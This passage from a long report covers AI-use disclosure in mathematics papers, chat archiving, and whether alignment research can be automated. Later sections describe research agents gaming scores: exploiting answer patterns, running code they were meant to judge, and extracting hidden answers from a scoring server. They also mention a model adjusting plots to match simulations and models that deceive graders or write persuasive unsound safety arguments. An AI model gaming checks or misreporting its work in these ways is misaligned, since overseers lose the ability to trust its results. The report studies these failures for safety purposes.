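| AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

If the statements are accurate, AI contributed to the mathematics in at least 35% of the papers. The figure could be as high as 91% if AI also contributed to the mathematics in all 85 papers without a statement. De Bie thinks one third is probably too low. The week may not have been typical, since it came just after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, when many mathematicians were thinking about AI.

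The 85 papers with no AI disclosure are hard to interpret. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, list four possible explanations: authors may have used no AI, used it in ways they considered minor, used it substantially and chosen not to say so, or never thought about the question. The draft standard includes a question for researchers about whether journals should require a statement in every paper, even if it only confirms that there was nothing to disclose. De Bie wants authors to record when they used no AI.

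De Bie emailed each paper's authors and got 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement about their AI use, but some refuse to name the model. De Bie would like authors to name it, identify the theorem or lemma they used it on, say whether they used it to explore, prove or review, and disclose any funding or early access from AI companies. Springer has told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it will make AI statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of 2026.

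Guo disagrees about naming the model and thinks authors should normally describe what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. That could be enough to decide credit, but it isn't enough to repeat the work, which may require the exact model version.

### What should authors have to report?

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) that journals and conferences should require detailed AI disclosures. Kretschmer came to see the issue as urgent while reviewing submissions to SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six of these were easy to spot. One of the others got positive scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages but hadn't noticed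 that the later proofs had no substance. One team admitted that they had never read their own submission and were testing whether it could get past the referees.

SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer calls its policy so vague that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it rarely faced any penalty, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help. This experience supports a more detailed rule, but people who submit a paper they haven't read will probably not fill in a longer form honestly unless someone checks it and there is a penalty for lying.

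Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, argues in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* that most disclosures of AI use assign credit but don't describe a method. Naming the model that proved three lemmas is one example. Huiberts makes the same complaint about the template for STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference. Under the heading "AI methodology", authors fill in only the name of the tool, a brief description of its use and the sections it affected.

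Mathematicians could do without a methods section when they all worked in roughly the same way, by reading, talking at a whiteboard and going for walks. Now that they have a choice of methods, Huiberts wants them to spend about a page on the one they used. They would report how many times they prompted each model, what percentage of those sessions produced the key ideas, what it cost and what hints they gave, and they would share the raw chats. Only the people who ran the model can answer some of these questions, and they may have to do so before they publish, because new models can be trained on a public proof. Nobody can then find out how often those models would have produced the proof without that training.

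Huiberts also describes an audit that was possible only by accident. Marcin Polkowski announced popso, an optimization program made with AI and supposedly "written from scratch". Comments that Claude left in the code show that it had used two existing programs as a direct reference. A one-line statement that Claude wrote the code would have been true but would not have disclosed this.

The advisory group AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release their results and got more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it first asks the companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If they do it anyway, AGMAI wants them to publish the model's name, the prompts, the reasoning or a summary of it, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. They should also document what led them to use AI on that problem, such as the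 rumors behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve.

AGMAI and Huiberts both want failures reported, but AGMAI means the other problems that the model couldn't solve, which readers need to judge how capable it is. To repeat the discovery, readers need the number of failed sessions on the same problem, which is what Huiberts wants reported. A company could follow AGMAI's rules exactly and still leave readers unsure whether to expect two reruns or 299. AGMAI's rules are also weaker for an audit, because they allow summarized reasoning and recommend releasing the original outputs without requiring it. Huiberts's list is better for a company that wants readers to believe its account of who did what.

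### Objections to publishing everything

Authors could lose priority if they publish their prompts too early, as Buckmaster and Alpöge might have done in August. This is a reason to wait until the result is out, but after that there is much less to protect.

Privacy is a more lasting problem, because a research chat can contain a colleague's unpublished idea or an unkind remark about a referee. Removing a chat after it has been shared may not remove every copy. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that nearly 50,000 shared ChatGPT conversations had been removed from Google's search index, but 110,000 were still in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. Many users had probably meant to share a link with one friend. Researchers should therefore read a chat before they share it, and mark any cuts so that readers know something is missing.

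Some authors will find the extra work excessive. Weaver and colleagues try to limit it by requiring disclosure only when AI substantively shapes or replaces human judgment or otherwise substantively affects the research, so authors needn't report a spelling check. In their draft, they also ask whether authors should document how they verified the AI's output, and they acknowledge that some researchers would consider this disproportionate. The work is much lighter for authors who save their chats as they go than for those who have to reconstruct months of conversations when a referee asks for them.

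*AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that better disclosure forms won't protect honest authors, because reviewers get no guidance on how to interpret disclosures and may mark down the authors who make them. It cites a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career respondents had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and 47% were willing to. If disclosure is voluntary, saying nothing is the safer choice. This supports Kretschmer's compulsory rule, as long as reviewers also learn not to treat every disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing.

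Nobody will read most of what gets published. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. At three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need more than 700 years to finish. But an auditor can read the human prompts, which are a tiny part of the total, and search for the first message that mentions a particular idea or paper.

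Random samples are also useful for some questions. If one message in twenty contains a certain kind of error, a random sample of 59 messages has a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same calculation as for reruns. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a single decisive hint among 2.7 million messages, so an auditor looking for one needs the full log and a good way to search it.

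### Will the record still be there?

A shared chat link is the easiest record to publish, but it is also one of the easiest to lose, because either the user or the AI company can remove the page. For one of the ten proofs that Huang compares, the only citation is a link to a ChatGPT conversation. If that link stops working, readers can repeat the comparison only if someone saved a copy.

A saved copy can also lack the conversation. A copy of the web page for Tao's ChatGPT conversation about the Jacobian counterexample, saved on 22 July 2026, contains the site's menus and login buttons but none of the messages. The page probably loads the conversation separately, so software that saves only the basic page misses it. The 110,000 conversations in the Wayback Machine show that archiving can work, but an author should open the saved copy to check that it contains the chat.

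A researcher who archives a saved ChatGPT page could also publish their own IP address without meaning to. In *edition 6 the curious case of chatgpt share*, a newsletter writer found IP addresses in the code of archived ChatGPT pages. When a colleague opened a shared chat through two different connections, the address in the code changed, which suggests that it belongs to whoever opened the page. A plain text export avoids exposing the address.

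Ordinary web links don't last well either. According to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), 26% of 5.4 million links that the Pew Research Center collected from 2013 to 2023 were dead, and the Wayback Machine had rescued 16%. A repository is safer. Richard Tobin of the University of Edinburgh deposited the dataset of Hiberlink, a project about dead links in academic papers, in a repository and included the address of the project's website. The dataset is still there, but the website's address expired and its new owner uses it to sell virtual data rooms.

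AGMAI recommends that companies put their results in repositories that no AI company controls. Each deposit should have a permanent identifier that still leads to the file if the repository changes its web addresses, and the repository should record any later changes to the file. *Infinity Machine* similarly uses Zenodo, a public research repository, and publishes a digital fingerprint of its files so that readers can detect alterations.

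Depositing a chat in a repository doesn't show whether the author edited it beforehand, and a fingerprint only reveals changes made after the deposit. The author can't easily rewrite the messages behind a chat link, because they come from the company's servers. If authors publish both the link and the deposited file, readers can compare the two while the link still works.

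## What do these records imply for automating alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Several AI companies want models to do much of this research while people choose the goals and check the results. The records from mathematics are some of the best public evidence on whether that can work, because they show models doing original research with varying amounts of human direction. They support the plan fairly well for the parts of alignment research that a test can score, but much less for the parts that depend on judgment, which include some of the most important questions.

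### From a 2023 proposal to company policy

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team hoped to avoid aligning a vastly superhuman system directly by first aligning one AI researcher about as capable as a person, then running many copies of it to work out how to align more powerful systems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave it four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team, but Leike continued working on the idea at Anthropic.

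The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the plan at length in April 2025. In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), he called safe automation "basically the key question for solving alignment". In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that people alone may be too slow if AI advances quickly. His milestone is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. The plan could fail because people can't evaluate the AI's work, because the AI secretly works against them, or because they don't devote enough time and computing power to it. Carlsmith expects empirical research, which tests ideas by experiment, to be easier to automate than conceptual research. He hopes automating the experiments will then help with the conceptual questions.

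In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent version in order to criticize it. In this version, developers first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that they aren't covertly pursuing goals of their own. As the agents improve, they take over a growing share of the research.

Anthropic has adopted much of this. Its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automation is increasingly important "to let safety research keep pace" as AI begins to build itself. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), the company is least certain whether anyone can solve alignment once AI systems improve themselves, limited only by computing power. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring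 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Anthropic therefore wants models to do more of the research under human supervision.

### The argument from mathematics

Someone who takes encouragement from the mathematical records could argue as follows:

1. Models have produced correct and important mathematics with little human help.
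2. They could do this because people or programs can catch wrong claims, failed attempts cost little, and experts can judge whether a result answers the question.
3. Alignment research meets the same conditions.
4. Models can therefore do much of alignment research too, provided that people direct and check it.

The unit distance disproof alone is good evidence for the first premise. Low success rates don't undermine it, because a model that fails 19 times out of 20 is still useful if somebody can recognize the one success.

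Checking is therefore the most important condition in the second premise. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 50 of them are right. A checker that passes 90% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones will pass 45 right claims and 95 wrong ones, so 68% of the claims it passes are wrong. People found almost exactly that share of wrong answers when they read what Aletheia's verifier had passed on the Erdős problems. Lean would pass none of the 95 wrong claims, so with Lean a 5% success rate only wastes compute. In a field with few experts and no formal checker like Lean, easy retries could make things worse by producing convincing errors faster than anyone can find them.

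Whether alignment research meets these conditions depends on the task. One easily scored task is training a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Researchers can collect several kinds of jailbreak, keep some hidden and measure how often the trained model complies. If a method fails, they can try another on a small model within the hour.

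A much harder task is to get a model to report what it knows when people can't see the truth for themselves. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 with the story of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI knows the diamond is gone, but the people watching the screen don't. If they reward answers that match what they see, they will penalize the AI for telling the truth and reward it for saying the diamond is still there. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, count this among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

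| Condition | Proof in Lean | Resisting jailbreaks | Reporting what the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can catch wrong claims | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Mostly, with hidden tests | Not where people can't see the truth |
| Failed attempts cost little | Yes | Yes, on small models | In experiments, but perhaps not in real use |
| Experts can judge the result | Usually | Usually | Only in part, with no agreed standard |

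The third premise is therefore true of some alignment research, perhaps much of it, but false of other parts. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that many alignment research tasks are typical software and machine learning work, such as debugging complex code and finding good training data. A model that can do this work for one purpose can probably do it for another.

A failed check also does unusually little harm in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after publishing them, and nobody was harmed. If a company releases a dangerous system because of a wrong safety argument, it may not get a second attempt. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader made a similar comparison with research on making AI more capable. Developers can measure that research by revenue and recover from failures, but they have to evaluate alignment research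 with human judgment, which may be faulty. The reader concluded that alignment may be harder to automate, no matter how hard people work at it. That seems right for the vault problem, but less so for jailbreaks.

### Nine copies of Claude and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem it chose because it was easy to score. The task is to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for future systems more capable than people.

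The score is the fraction of the gap between the two models that the training closes. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right if trained on the correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% right after training on the weak model's answers, it has closed half the gap and the score is 0.5. The score would be 0 if it got 60% right and 1 if it got 80% right.

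In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first set a human baseline. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where the model has to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which had separate workspaces and shared findings on a forum. The copies proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a separate server for scoring. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

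The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large to dismiss, but the conditions favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent their own. The agents could also submit unlimited answers, and so keep whatever happened to score well on that particular test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made it less useful as a final test.

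Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at judging code.

The gain from one of the agents' methods did not carry over to a full-size commercial model. When the team tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. The test therefore leaves open whether the best method would have transferred. Wen and colleagues suspect that they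 applied the tested method badly, and note that they tried only a simple way of getting the model's preferences.

The agents also gamed the score in ways no one on the team had predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it every time, ignoring the weak model. On the coding task, an agent was supposed to train a model to judge whether code worked, but it ran the code instead. Others used the scoring server to find some of the hidden answers. When the team blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, and concludes that people have to inspect both the results and the methods.

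In this experiment, people chose the problem, designed the score, hid the answers and caught the cheating. They also gave each agent a vague research direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, all nine agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The newsletter Import AI (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes proposing research directions as the only meaningful role that a person played, which leaves out the other work. As in the mathematical cases, most of the human work came before the agents started or after they finished.

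### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach on ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the problem in a small model without making the model less capable. Each attempt took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

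The scoring was harder to game this time. The agents never saw the test questions, and they had to improve on three to five tests at once. The team combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. The team also kept another test completely hidden from the agents.

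The top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, though the larger models were still research models, not a company's main product.

The team compared the agents with 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities.

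Unlike in normal research, the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people had about four ideas per problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both differences and don't treat this as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

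The team's other finding is more relevant to who steers the research. The team started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so in this setting an expert's initial idea added little or nothing. However, all the runs began with the same survey of published research, so none worked entirely without human ideas. People had also chosen which failures to study and which tests to use. The choice of tests mattered because when the agents optimized for a single test, their methods failed to generalize.

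Both Anthropic experiments gave the agents a fairly narrow problem. A test by Epoch AI required more originality. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This goal also had a numerical score, so a score alone isn't enough for agents to succeed. But these early results cover only one paper, and another might have been easier to match.

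### What the companies' own records show

AI companies have far more records of AI-assisted research than they publish, and some released figures based on them in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that agents complete 46% of certain research tasks without help.

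| Company | Figure | What it counts | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | AI research and development work | Claude led the work under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| Google DeepMind | 88% | Changes to code | A person had to steer or contribute |
| OpenAI | 46% | Research tasks of two to four hours | Agents finished without human help |

Google's 88% measures how often a human was needed, while Claude's figure measures how often the model led, so the remaining 12% doesn't show that Google's models work alone less than half as often as Claude does. Suppose a team makes 100 code changes. In 80 of them, a model chooses the approach and writes nearly all the code, and a person corrects one detail. People make the other 20 by themselves. If leading means choosing the approach and doing most of the work, the model led 80% of the changes. But by Google's measure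 100% of them needed a human, because a person contributed to every change.

The companies also count different kinds of work. A code change is a set of edits submitted together, which can be one line or several thousand. Anthropic's measure covers all research and development, which can include work that may not change any code, such as reading results or deciding to abandon an experiment. A company could score high on one measure and low on the other just because of how its researchers divide up their work.

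Anthropic's 26% also depends on ratings from its own models, which may be too generous or too harsh about work by a similar model. As with labelling transcripts on a smaller scale, a person needs to check a sample of the ratings. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would be a good opportunity to check for this bias.

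None of the three figures is specifically about alignment research. Even if Claude led 26% of all the work, its share of the alignment research could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic has also used its records to test steering directly, by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but it also describes this as a test of whether Claude could pick a better step. If 64% is how often Claude's choice was better, Claude was already the better guide at these moments, but if it is how often the two agreed, it doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. Either way, this is a good use of a transcript, because it tests what the model would have done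 at the point where a person made the decision.

Between August and October 2026, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had some access to Anthropic and spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

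METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check it. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. METR's involvement makes the conclusion more credible than a company's word alone, but it doesn't replace a public record. The estimate also rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about conceptual alignment research.

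Google's report found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. Yet on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI systems that help scientists build the next ones, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Things may have changed in the weeks between, or AI help may only be keeping progress at its usual rate as the problems get harder, but outsiders can't tell without the underlying records.

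### A researcher that has learned to please graders

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia reported that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

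If he is right, the problem is especially serious for alignment research, which often produces arguments that a system is safe. Suppose a model writes 100 such arguments, half of them sound. Graders accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, so 10 of the 55 arguments they accept (18%) are unsound. The developers then train the model to win the graders' approval. It still writes 50 unsound arguments, but they are more persuasive, and the graders now accept 60% of them. The graders still accept 90% of the sound ones, so 30 of the 75 arguments they accept (40%) are unsound. The higher approval rate looks like progress, but the share of accepted arguments that are unsound has more than doubled.

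Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no intention of sabotaging alignment research could still produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments". They attribute this risk to the field's many fuzzy tasks, which are hard to supervise and where people can miss errors.

The published records contain milder examples of the same behavior. Claude adjusted Schwartz's physics plots until they matched the simulations, and the agents in Anthropic's April experiment exploited the scoring. Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". These records support Christiano's claim that models sometimes pursue the score at the expense of the work, though nothing in them comes close to a takeover or shows that his three-year forecast is right.

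One reply is that supervisors can inspect an AI researcher far more closely than a human colleague. They can keep every message, draft and failed experiment, which few people would agree to hand over. Wen and colleagues note that their agents' logs include the dead ends that scientists usually leave out of papers. Supervisors can also return an agent to an earlier point, change one instruction and see whether it behaves differently, which they can't do with a person.

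Chen and colleagues took this further in the August experiment. Before training began, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't revise the paper after seeing the results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This procedure makes it much harder for an agent to invent a justification once it knows what worked, and mathematicians who publish their chats afterwards have nothing like it.

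Logs are most useful for finding out what an agent did, such as whether it ran the code it was supposed to judge. They are less useful for deciding whether an argument is right. Schwartz had the whole draft and still needed hours to trace its wrong formula. The model's written reasoning may also omit what influenced it, and people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. The monitors in the August experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the research agents, so they could easily miss the same errors.

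Another reply is that companies can start with the parts of alignment research that they can score. This seems sensible, because if agents can reduce jailbreaks and deception for a few dollars an hour, human researchers will have more time for what Wen and colleagues call "vaguer, riskier bets". But the scored problems could take up most of the research effort, because work on them produces steady, visible progress, while work on the vault problem may produce no visible results for a year.

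Anthropic hopes that scored research will eventually help with unscored questions. If agents find a method that lets weak models supervise strong ones across many subjects, people could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as whether a research project is well designed. But scoring the April experiment required the correct answers, which only the researchers had. Nobody has correct answers to fuzzy questions, so people would have to trust that a method that worked on chat, mathematics and code also works on them. The second-best method in April worked on two of those three subjects and made the model worse on the third.

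Researchers could test that trust by borrowing an idea from First Proof, whose organizers knew the answers before anyone else saw the questions. One group could train a hidden fault into a model, or put a subtle error into a safety argument, and ask automated researchers to assess it without telling them or their supervisors what is wrong. It could then count how many faults the agents find and how often the supervisors conclude from a confident report that nothing is wrong. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so a good result would be only moderately reassuring, but a bad one would be a strong reason not to rely on the agents' safety assessments.
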